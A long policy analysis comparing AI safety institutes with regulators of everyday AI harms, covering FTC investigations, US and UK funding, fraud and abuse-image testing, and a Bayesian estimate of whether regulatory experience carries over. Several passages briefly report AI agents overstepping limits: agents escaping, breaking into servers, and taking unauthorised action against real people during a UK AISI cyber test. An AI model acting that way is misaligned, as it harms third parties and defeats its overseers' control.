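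On 14 October the commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, compared with 20 pages for the demand it sent OpenAI in 2023. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that they asked for four kinds of material:

- records of security incidents
- documents on safeguards
- marketing materials
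- documents on privacy policies

The FTC also planned to question senior executives and later send demands to other AI organisations. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the demands to CBS News. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reported that the commission also expected to examine METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A consumer regulator might therefore review the work of the outside testers that developers rely on.

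The legal basis is the ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the commission had used against DoNotPay and Everalbum. The stated subject is harm to consumers, but an agent that breaks into another company's servers may do serious damage without injuring consumers in the way the law requires. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission could also argue deception if a developer told customers that its safeguards were reliable while its own records showed otherwise.

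This is not frontier-risk work in the same sense as CAISSI's tests, because the records could show what an agent did and what its developer knew, but not what the next model could do. Still, the two kinds of work overlap. The FTC, like the European Commission, can compel a company to hand over evidence about an escaped agent, while CAISSI has to ask for it. If the FTC passed technical findings to CAISSI, consumer law would help address a frontier risk even if the FTC never tested a model.

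Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, believes companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He also wants to hold them responsible for harm their products cause, and avoids speaking of AI tools as if they were people. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

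Ferguson also gained a role in coordinating AI policy across the government. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists Ferguson among the force's other leaders, alongside Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

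Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Two of the four leaders have therefore run a harm regulator, while none works for NIST or CAISI. This is some evidence that regulatory experience reached the top of American AI policy in 2026. It is weaker evidence that regulatory capacity did, since a chairman can join a committee without bringing the investigators and lawyers who do a regulator's work.

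El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Clayton described a method he might borrow from finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. Financial regulators have long records of losses to work from, but nobody has such records for AI agents.

The group's powers were unclear. Trump told it to keep the United States ahead in AI and manage the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It had 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, and was also expected to examine how companies report AI incidents. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether he would set safety standards or review the most advanced models.

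Within a week, the group responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by telling the whole industry to report incidents to the government immediately and repair the damage. Trump's announcement had not mentioned any power to enforce such a rule.

The administration's broader policy was to rely on existing law. Trump rejected new regulation, saying the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" could deal with bad uses of AI. Executive Order 14409 had directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and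 is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also used existing consumer protection laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit concerns an ordinary consumer harm. In this case and the FTC's inquiry, regulators and prosecutors who handle such harms pursued frontier developers without becoming responsible for testing their models.

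The policy is the closest the United States has come to acting on the literal version of the transfer claim, because Trump expected existing enforcers to deal with companies whose agents had escaped. But his administration also had the NSA assess cyber skills and kept CAISSI's testing programme, so it did not leave catastrophic risks to those enforcers alone.

### UK AISI over the same months

The British institute had much more money than CAISI and closer links to other parts of government. The table's comparison draws mainly on Transformer's account from the summer of 2026.

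| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80–90 million, judging by the two published comparisons | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a government loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | A small team with some of Washington's strongest technical staff |
| Findings in developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several vulnerabilities | None |
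| Public research | A framework on fraud and cybercrime in February and a study of sycophancy in April | An earlier evaluation of China's DeepSeek, then no public model assessments after the June halt |
| Links to the rest of government | Its technology chief advises the prime minister, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Security agencies test models with it, but the White House made the main decisions |

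Press reports give different figures for CAISI's budget because the Associated Press left out a $10 million loan spread over two years. It put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer, which included the loan, put it at about $15 million for 2026 and the British budget at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

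The lack of American findings in the developers' documents is harder to interpret. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities and reported them privately, especially after officials told it to stop publishing. But Transformer also reported that UK AISI routinely found weaknesses that other government agencies had missed. UK AISI's larger team could run more tests, and the institute had been building that team since 2023, while CAISI went through two directors in a few months.

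The institute owed little of this strength to regulators of everyday AI harms. Its links to the security services had grown closer since its founding. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer reported that the institute also contributes to British regulators' work, as its founders intended. Its influence had limits because the most important developers were American and gave it access voluntarily.

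### Bills in Congress

Before the summer's incidents, American legislators were already considering how to give CAISI a firmer position. No statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can reduce or reassign them without asking Congress.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and receive further powers. The House Science Committee considered the bill in the last week of June. Some members wanted to authorise much more money, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expected the bill's extra money to help CAISI do its present work only a little better.

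A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. These powers would bring CAISI closer to being a regulator than any of its earlier mandates did.

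The draft also contained a provision to override state AI laws, which most Democrats found too broad. In July Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced the draft and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Some legislators were discussing whether to move CAISI to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The energy department already had national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

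Another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, approaches testing from a civil rights perspective. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the bills that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Such a law could make testing before release normal for everyday harms as well.

The NSA received its role from Trump's order rather than from Congress. Another president could cancel that order, as Trump cancelled Biden's, so the role is less secure than one set out in law. In November the Associated Press still put CAISSI's yearly allocation at $10 million, so neither of the proposed increases had taken effect. Trump's opposition to new AI regulation made it harder to pass the draft's licensing scheme for auditors.

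## 2023–2026: What passed between harm regulators and frontier-risk bodies

A frontier-risk body could still gain staff, methods and powers from harm regulators after it was founded. Most of the documented exchanges come from the UK, and in these UK AISI usually applied its own testing skills to everyday harms such as fraud, child sexual abuse images and dependence on chatbots. There is much less evidence that regulators' experience reached the people who test models for weapons risks or loss of control.

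### Staff

A fraud investigator could help a frontier-risk body design realistic tests, and a model tester could show a regulator how chatbots fail. The simplest way to arrange this is a secondment, in which someone works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns. There is no public record of a secondment between CAISI and the FTC, or between UK AISI and any of the three regulators closest to its work: Ofcom, the communications regulator; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects financial consumers.

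Most of the exchanges that governments have announced are between institutes. According to AISI, its April 2024 agreement with the American institute was meant to enable "expert talent transfers". The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, of May 2026, made exchanges with the Australian institute possible. Specialists have also moved in both directions between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator but whose remit includes frontier models.

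A frontier-risk body can gain knowledge of everyday harms without getting it from a regulator. At least one person, Andrew Strait, brought experience of such harms to UK AISI from outside government. He worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect people and society. In 2024 he and his colleagues Davies and Birtwistle wrote a critique of UK AISI that All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* cites. He later co-wrote UK AISI's main study of fraud.

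Pay and secrecy are the most likely obstacles to staff exchanges. Regulators and institutes both compete with AI companies that pay far more, so a regulator with only a few AI specialists has reason to keep them. Anyone who joins a team working on weapons risks may need a security clearance, and an institute tester on loan to a regulator might have to conceal what she knows about an unreleased model. But no institute has publicly explained why these exchanges are so rare.

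### Fraud tests

A test method used in UK AISI's fraud study moved from scientific assistance to an everyday harm, the opposite direction to the one the transfer claim implies. In late 2024, according to AISI's list of its posts, the institute published a method for judging models as scientific assistants by giving them "long-form tasks", which follow a piece of work through several steps instead of asking a single question. In February 2026 it used long-form tasks to measure how far models could help criminals commit fraud.

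In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues describe tests for three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and frauds in which the criminal poses as a company's chief executive. They developed the tests with law enforcement and policy experts. Each test has several exchanges with a model, because criminals plan a fraud in stages and can try another approach if a model refuses. An earlier experiment by Heiding and Lermen used only single prompts. They had six models write phishing emails in 240 interactions, and the emails deceived 11% of their older volunteers. The experiment did not test whether a model could help someone through an entire crime.

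The institute tested 14 models in 20,000 evaluations and concluded that text-based models gave little practical help with fraud or cybercrime, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). "Uncensored" models with downloadable weights posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. The study covered only text, so it did not measure how much a cloned voice would help someone impersonate a chief executive.

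The tests could still fill a gap for regulators. The AI Security Institute pointed out that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports of AI-assisted crime do not always specify which model the criminal used. A regulator that relies on complaints would struggle to learn which models help criminals most, whereas a laboratory test can compare models directly.

The institute also gained some knowledge, since people who deal with real fraud helped shape the scenarios. This modestly supports the looser version of the transfer claim. The institute might use the same partnerships to make its tests for severe cyberattacks more realistic, but it has not published an example of doing so.

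### Child sexual abuse images

UK AISI's work on child sexual abuse images went further because it included help with a new law. Under British law, creating or possessing such images was a crime in every context, so developers and child protection groups could not test directly whether a model would produce them. Most companies relied on indirect methods.

In November 2025 the UK government introduced legislation to allow this testing under strict conditions. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the technology and home secretaries would be able to authorise AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models. The foundation had received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 the year before.

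AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published that December, says the institute helped shape the legislation. The institute was also to work with the Home Office on the conditions for testing, consulting companies, police, academics and child safety groups. These conditions would have to prevent images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing. Other tests can also produce dangerous results, such as a working recipe for a weapon. Procedures designed for abuse images could therefore be useful for catastrophic risks, although there is no record yet of anyone reusing them.

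The institute also wrote a safety protocol with Thorn (2025), a child protection organisation. They recommended ways for developers to make models less likely to produce abuse images, and for model hosts to monitor misuse and control access. They also identified unsolved technical problems, including how to detect such images reliably in training data. The protocol was voluntary, and in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government whether it would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

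This is the closest British case to a transfer of legal powers, but ministers would hold the new power to authorise testers, and the institute gained no authority over developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, received powers that legislators adapted from laws on products and online platforms.

### Chatbots and persuasion

Several of UK AISI's studies of chatbot users cover issues that regulators also handle. According to Wikipedia, the institute found that nearly 10% of UK citizens used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. In April 2026 it reported that how people phrase a question affects how likely a model is to agree with them. That June it published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

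The institute's largest published experiment on people was about persuasion and had over 76,000 participants, according to its director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. The experiment can inform work on both everyday and severe risks, since a persuasive chatbot could mislead one customer or spread disinformation to millions of people. The UK government recognised this overlap in 2023, when its plan for the institute listed persuasion under both the dual-use and the societal evaluations.

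Ofcom or the ICO could use these findings without an agreement with UK AISI, because the institute published them. But there is no public record of either regulator opening a case or changing a rule because of them.

### Inspect and other shared methods

UK AISI has also made its testing software, Inspect, available for free since 2024. Inspect can run a conversation with a model, let the model use software tools, and have another model grade its answers. For example, a financial regulator could use it to check whether a bank's chatbot recommends unsuitable loans. The regulator would still have to write the questions, decide what counts as a bad answer, and get access to the chatbot.

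Beaumont wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and the institute's related tools, but named no regulators. Regulators may still have downloaded the software, since nobody has to announce using it.

A method from ordinary computer security has moved the other way. In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Normally, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the maker usually has time to fix it before the finder publishes the details. The same process could help a researcher who discovers how to make a model ignore its safeguards. Here experience with a common problem helped with frontier models, as the transfer claim predicts. But the centre is a security agency rather than a harm regulator, so the case is weak evidence on whether experience enforcing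 consumer or privacy law helps too.

In the United States, CAISI's known exchanges of test methods are with security agencies and UK AISI. CAISI worked with the defence, energy and homeland security departments through the TRAINS taskforce. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. UK AISI published the result about six weeks after American officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. No public record shows the FTC or another American consumer regulator using one of CAISI's tests.

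### Access to models and company secrets

A regulator would gain a great deal from seeing a model before customers do. UK AISI gets this access only because developers agree to it, and it learns trade secrets in the process. *Looking ahead* (2025), a study of possible cooperation between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, advises both to remember that the institute holds companies' proprietary information while the office is a regulator. They also have different relationships with defence agencies. Developers might well share less if they expected their test results to reach an authority that could fine them.

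The UK government planned for the institute and regulators to share information voluntarily, subject to privacy and data law. It did not give regulators a right to see the institute's test results. It also suggested that the institute could support a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to public safety bodies, where regulators did not already provide one.

Security may now be a further obstacle. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. That October it described changes to make its tests of dangerous capabilities more secure. Tighter controls make it harder to lend such tests to a regulator without comparable facilities.

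The split between early access to models and legal power over them became a political issue after Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that UK AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million such images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records her asking whether the government should review its voluntary approach. A minister had just described the voluntary requirements as an addition to mandatory regulation. Even a perfect test would not have given the institute the power to delay the product, so Dodds's example does not show that its tests were poor.

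### Limits of the public record

The lack of documented exchanges with regulators suggests that few took place, but doesn't prove it. UK AISI's website lists more than 90 posts about its work up to late October 2026. Their titles and summaries mention the National Cyber Security Centre, foreign institutes, AI companies and the government's Future of Work Unit, but not Ofcom, the ICO or the FCA. The institute would probably have publicised a major partnership with one of these regulators, as it did with the others.

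Smaller forms of help could easily go unrecorded, because officials can answer a regulator's questions by phone and security rules may prevent them from discussing a joint project. Beaumont mentioned exercises and briefings "across government" without listing everyone who attended. Transformer gave no example of the institute contributing to regulators' work. The evidence therefore suggests that visible cooperation with regulators was limited, but it doesn't show that none took place.

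### Money for regulators and institutes

The UK government gave its institute far more money than it gave its regulators to improve their AI skills. The table shows the main announcements.

| Date | Recipient | Amount and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, later UK AISI | An initial £100 million, first for infrastructure and procurement and later mainly for safety research |
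| February 2024 | Regulators | £10 million to "jumpstart" their AI capabilities |
| June 2025 | UK AISI | £240 million in the government's multi-year Spending Review |
| September 2025 | Regulators | £2.7 million for AI projects, partly to speed up approvals |

The £10 million was part of the government's reply to comments on its 2023 white paper, which had left AI to existing regulators. Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, asked whether it would satisfy critics who thought ministers had been too slow to equip those regulators. If ministers had split the £10 million equally among the 13 regulators they asked for AI plans that year, each would have received about £770,000. In the same package, the government gave £90 million to nine AI research hubs, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024).

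The money was also slow to arrive. Later in 2024 a minister told Parliament that the government was still designing the fund and would allocate it over two financial years, according to Parallel Parliament. By June 2025 the government had awarded UK AISI its £240 million, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The two announcements for regulators total £12.7 million, about 5% of that, though the £2.7 million may have come from the earlier £10 million fund.

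The comparison exaggerates the gap in one way, because regulators could spend part of their existing budgets on AI, whereas the institute's money paid for its whole operation. But regulators also had to supervise everything else in their fields.

Much of the regulators' extra money was meant to help them use AI, not to test it for dangerous behaviour. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* describes the £2.7 million as a way to streamline regulation and bring products to market faster. Electronic Specifier's *£2.7m government fund to support streamlining AI* lists the energy, aviation and nuclear regulators among those it would support. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords about a tool that would help the medicines regulator analyse how drugs interact in heart patients (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such projects may teach regulators how AI systems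 fail, but give them little practice in investigating a developer that conceals a problem.

The regulators also pooled some of their own expertise through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the competition authority. The forum says it has held joint sessions on using generative AI (DRCF, 2026). In April 2024 the four regulators opened a shared advice service for companies whose products raised questions for more than one of them. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that the year-long pilot received 30 applications and gave full answers to nine organisations and partial help to 11. The pilot was useful practice in working together, but the companies asked about ordinary compliance rather than weapons risks.

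### Official reviews of regulators' readiness

British parliamentary committees found weaknesses in how regulators had prepared for AI, even in the regulators' own fields. The House of Commons Treasury Committee spent almost a year on its inquiry. In January 2026 it concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about risks to consumers and the financial system, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). HFW's *AI in financial services* lists three dangers to financial stability that the committee identified: cyberattacks, dependence on a few American technology companies, and automated traders that all react in the same way.

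The committee called for AI-specific stress tests, according to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*. In a stress test, a financial regulator describes a severe shock, such as a sudden market fall, and examines how firms would cope. The method could suit catastrophic risks better than complaint handling does, because it prepares institutions for events that have not yet happened.

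The committee also asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It criticised ministers for not designating any of banks' important technology suppliers for financial supervision, although the power to do so was more than a year old. The FCA replied that it had done extensive work with firms.

A separate parliamentary committee, on human rights, questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly reported from the hearing that it would take closer cooperation between regulators and more money to deal effectively with AI's harms to human rights. A witness had earlier described "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing" in evidence to the inquiry, published by the UK Parliament.

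The week before that hearing, the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators asking them to work with her department on plans to enable safe innovation using AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nearly three years after the white paper had made regulators responsible for AI, ministers were still asking them to plan for it. Regulators had not yet developed the skills they might have passed on, which helps explain why so little reached the institute.

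### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

Strait and his colleagues made the fullest case for connecting the two kinds of body. Their essay, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in fields such as medicine. They argued that testing a model in a laboratory cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe, for three reasons:

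- Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit it.
- A small change after testing can alter a model's behaviour, so the version that customers use may differ from the one the institute examined.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a product, including how it changes their behaviour.

They also considered the institute's access too weak. Citing press reports, they wrote that three of the four main developers had failed to give it the early access to their latest models that it had requested. Even when it had access, it could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing the training data.

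They proposed that UK AISI work with well-funded regulators to test AI products in particular settings, perhaps starting with systems the government was trying out itself. They also wanted Parliament to give the institute and the regulators power to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. They compared this to medicine, where a regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale. They noted that established safety systems typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry fees might be necessary.

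Under this arrangement, regulators and frontier specialists would have worked on the same cases, which would have been a good test of the transfer claim. But the three reasons apply better to harms from ordinary use than to deliberate misuse of a dangerous capability. If a model can guide an attacker through making a pathogen, the risk exists whichever approved product contains the model. A power to block releases could also make developers more guarded about sharing information, although a legal right to that information would reduce the need for their goodwill.

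The UK government did not adopt the plan. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* still described the institute as working closely with security agencies, and regulators as responsible for AI in real-world settings. Meanwhile, voluntary access had become more productive than it looked in 2024. Beaumont reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, though the number does not show how much of each model its testers could examine.

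Other writers disagreed about how far to separate the work. Araujo and colleagues argued that sector agencies were better placed to handle AI's effects in their own sectors, but that a dedicated body was useful for the most advanced models because they change so quickly. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, was less satisfied with that division. He wrote in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all".

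Either arrangement risks duplicating work. Araujo and colleagues noted that critics already saw some overlap between safety institutes and older standards bodies. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that a single AI regulator for legal services could duplicate existing functions and create uncertainty. But regulators would also duplicate work if each built its own testing team. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study for the government, examined whether regulators wanted to share knowledge and resources instead. A shared testing team could give them access to scarce specialists without making UK AISI a regulator, provided companies let the team use information they had given the institute.

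## What a separate origin shows about the transfer claim

There is little record of exchanges between regulators and the new institutes, so sceptics of the transfer claim may point to how the institutes began. Their argument has three steps:

1. If work on everyday AI harms had built the capacity needed for catastrophic risks, governments would have given the new task to their harm regulators.
2. Governments mostly did not do that.
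3. Therefore, work on everyday harms had not built the capacity.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The history is much stronger evidence for the premise about what governments did than for the premise about what they would have done.

### Testing the argument

None of the ten bodies compared earlier began as a harm regulator, so governments mostly looked outside such regulators for this work. The EU is a partial exception because it gave its AI Office a regulator's powers and reused procedures from platform law. Supporters of the transfer claim can fairly say that the EU extended its laws on everyday harms, even though it did not give the work to an existing regulator.

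The claim that governments would have chosen a harm regulator if one had been capable is less certain. It assumes that ministers look for the most capable existing body and have no other reason to create a new one. It also treats capacity as all or nothing, when a regulator might have investigators and legal powers but nobody who can test a model. A government could then sensibly set up a new body and still benefit from what the regulator had learned.

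The Dutch algorithm unit gives the sceptics some support. After the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch politicians put the unit inside the data protection authority, which had investigated the scandal. So at least one government extended an existing regulator of everyday harms when the new work resembled the old. This suggests that governments see testing frontier models as a different kind of job, though they could be wrong.

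The conclusion combines a claim about 2023 with a claim about what practice can achieve. Regulators clearly lacked important parts of the capacity in April 2023, when none had access to unreleased frontier models and technical staff were scarce. This is evident without considering the institutes' origins. But ChatGPT was less than five months old, so regulators had hardly begun to deal with the harms of such systems. Their lack of skill then is weak evidence about what ten years of well-funded practice might produce.

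### Other reasons for creating a new body

Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes in detail but did not study why they emerged. The British founders gave some of their reasons, and the timing of events helps to test other possible reasons.

In June 2023 the UK government said its AI taskforce would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. According to *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a post from a British think tank, the vaccine team had a ring-fenced budget, fast approval from ministers and influence over several departments. The government created the Vaccine Taskforce even though Britain already had a medicines regulator that could judge vaccines. A government may set up a new body to move faster, so the new body is weak evidence that the existing regulator was incapable.

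The Frontier AI Taskforce had less freedom than this comparison suggests because, as it acknowledged, it followed its department's spending rules. In May 2024 its successor, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), hinted at the difficulties of building a start-up inside government. Much of the taskforce's speed probably came from the prime minister's support and a small, new team.

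Institute staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty". TIME's *Jade Leung* reports that Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. She said the move was worth it because a public-interest body should help decide how AI is governed.

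A new institute with a clear mission may have attracted people who would not have joined a regulator for the same salary. But pay rules alone do not explain the choice to create one, since a unit inside a ministry also faces government pay limits.

Cost may partly explain why the taskforce turned to safety. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, Hogarth said that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which would have used up most of the taskforce's initial £100 million. He called safety research "much less capital-intensive", so a government could still make a useful contribution.

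The Bletchley summit deadline helps to explain why the taskforce grew quickly and why the institute launched in November 2023. In September, Hogarth was appealing for more experts because the summit was eight weeks away. The deadline does not explain the original decision to put the taskforce in a ministry, because the UK government announced the taskforce in April, before it announced the summit in June. This is so even though a minister can set up a unit in her own department faster than Parliament can change a regulator's legal duties, which would suit a tight deadline.

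Political credit and control may have influenced where governments placed AI safety work. Sunak said the taskforce would "build our leadership in AI safety and development", and a prime minister can more easily claim credit for a new institute than for the work of an independent regulator. Politicians rarely give this as a reason, so it is hard to know how much it mattered. In the United States, Biden also had a legal reason to choose NIST, however much the FTC had learned, because his 2023 order could give NIST tasks and deadlines but could only encourage the FTC to act.

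After Sunak announced that three companies would give the UK early access to their models, British officials asked for the model weights, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They decided keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them, because the tests depended on voluntary access.

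This explains why the British institute might avoid enforcement powers, but the companies promised access only after the taskforce existed. Their preferences could have influenced how the taskforce developed without determining its origin.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest a more general reason in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Spreading protection across many agencies takes legislation, money and cooperation, and they think the US government has become bad at all of this, which makes action by the president alone look attractive. If they are right, a government might concentrate the work in one place even when many of its regulators could contribute usefully.

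Hogarth's account gives the sceptics some support. In his first progress report he quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this had to change if society was to manage the technology. He plainly thought the government as a whole lacked expertise. But he was explaining why he was hiring researchers, and he did not ask whether they could have worked at a regulator.

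Hogarth's later description of the institute's purpose calls for more caution. When the institute changed its name in 2025, he said its focus had been on security "from the start", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had also invited grant applications on manipulation and bias.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these other reasons. Suppose someone is 50% confident that experience with everyday harms provides useful capacity for catastrophic risks, and then learns that a government has created a new frontier-risk body. To update her confidence, she needs to estimate how likely the government was to do this if transfer works, and how likely if it doesn't.

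Suppose she thinks a new body was 60% likely if transfer works and 80% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%.

Her belief falls only slightly because a new body was likely either way. If she instead thinks governments nearly always extend a capable regulator, she might put the chance of a new body at 10% if capacity carries over. The table keeps that chance at 80% if capacity doesn't carry over. The calculation becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.45, and her belief falls to about 11%.

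| Chance of a new body if transfer works | Belief in transfer afterwards |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 10% | 11% |

The rival explanations support the upper half of the table. Britain created the Vaccine Taskforce alongside a capable regulator, and Biden had a legal reason to choose NIST. Both governments were therefore likely to choose a new body, or one outside the regulators, even if regulators had relevant skills. An estimate of 10% would make sense only if governments cared about little besides existing capacity.

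A stronger version of the transfer claim, that regulators could have done the whole job themselves, would lose more support because it makes a new body harder to explain. For that version, 30% might be a fairer figure than 60%, though the reasons of speed and politics would still apply.

The ten countries did not decide independently. The British process influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and the Seoul summit may have prompted Singapore's. If all ten decisions had been independent, the 60% and 80% estimates would reduce belief in transfer from 50% to about 5%. If the ten cases amount to only three independent decisions, belief falls to about 30%. Both results leave out evidence for transfer, such as the EU's reuse of its platform procedures, which would raise them.

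### What optimists can count as transfer

Optimists can argue that inherited skills and procedures are themselves a form of transfer. Stix and Maas made a similar point about policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), before any of the institutes existed. They wrote that current rules do not always transfer directly to new AI problems but are not irrelevant. Existing rules can be the second-best tool available, and using them is often better than waiting for new ones. The European Commission's reuse of its platform procedures for frontier models fits this description well.

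Optimists need a standard for what counts as transfer, though, because every new public body borrows something. A reasonable standard is whether the new body would have struggled without what it inherited. The Commission's procedures and powers probably meet this standard, since the British and American institutes began with nothing comparable. NIST's risk framework is a weaker case, because UK AISI ran similar model tests without one.

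Public attention may also transfer. Stix and Maas observed that visible incidents had driven AI policy, citing a pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions, an American law on AI in video interviews, and a Californian law requiring bots to identify themselves. Such controversies can teach legislators that AI needs oversight, which makes a later institute easier to create.

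The EU is again the best example. Legislators were already considering a bill about everyday AI harms when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add duties for the largest models instead of starting a new law. There is much less evidence of this in the UK, where Sunak's concern when he met visiting chief executives in May 2023 was extreme risks. TIME reports that he surprised them by asking about a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT's popularity may have mattered more to the British government than any earlier scandal over bias or privacy.

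### Rare disasters and repeated injuries

Sceptics can answer that the two kinds of risk require different ways of learning. A consumer regulator sees many similar injuries, and can punish a company and then check whether complaints fall. Nobody can learn about AI-assisted pandemics this way. Testers have to look for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, and may have to keep the results secret.

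*The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published by UK AISI in November 2024, describes three kinds of test. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick estimate of its skills. Specialists in particular threats then examine the model in realistic scenarios. In "human uplift" studies, people such as novices or computer science students attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI, and the institute measures whether the AI helps them.

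The institute does not publish all its results because some contain sensitive material. TIME reported that the companies agreed not to keep logs of its tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. Some researchers had feared that a company able to watch the tests might alter a model to hide unsafe behaviour. A consumer regulator that relies on a company's records does not usually face this problem.

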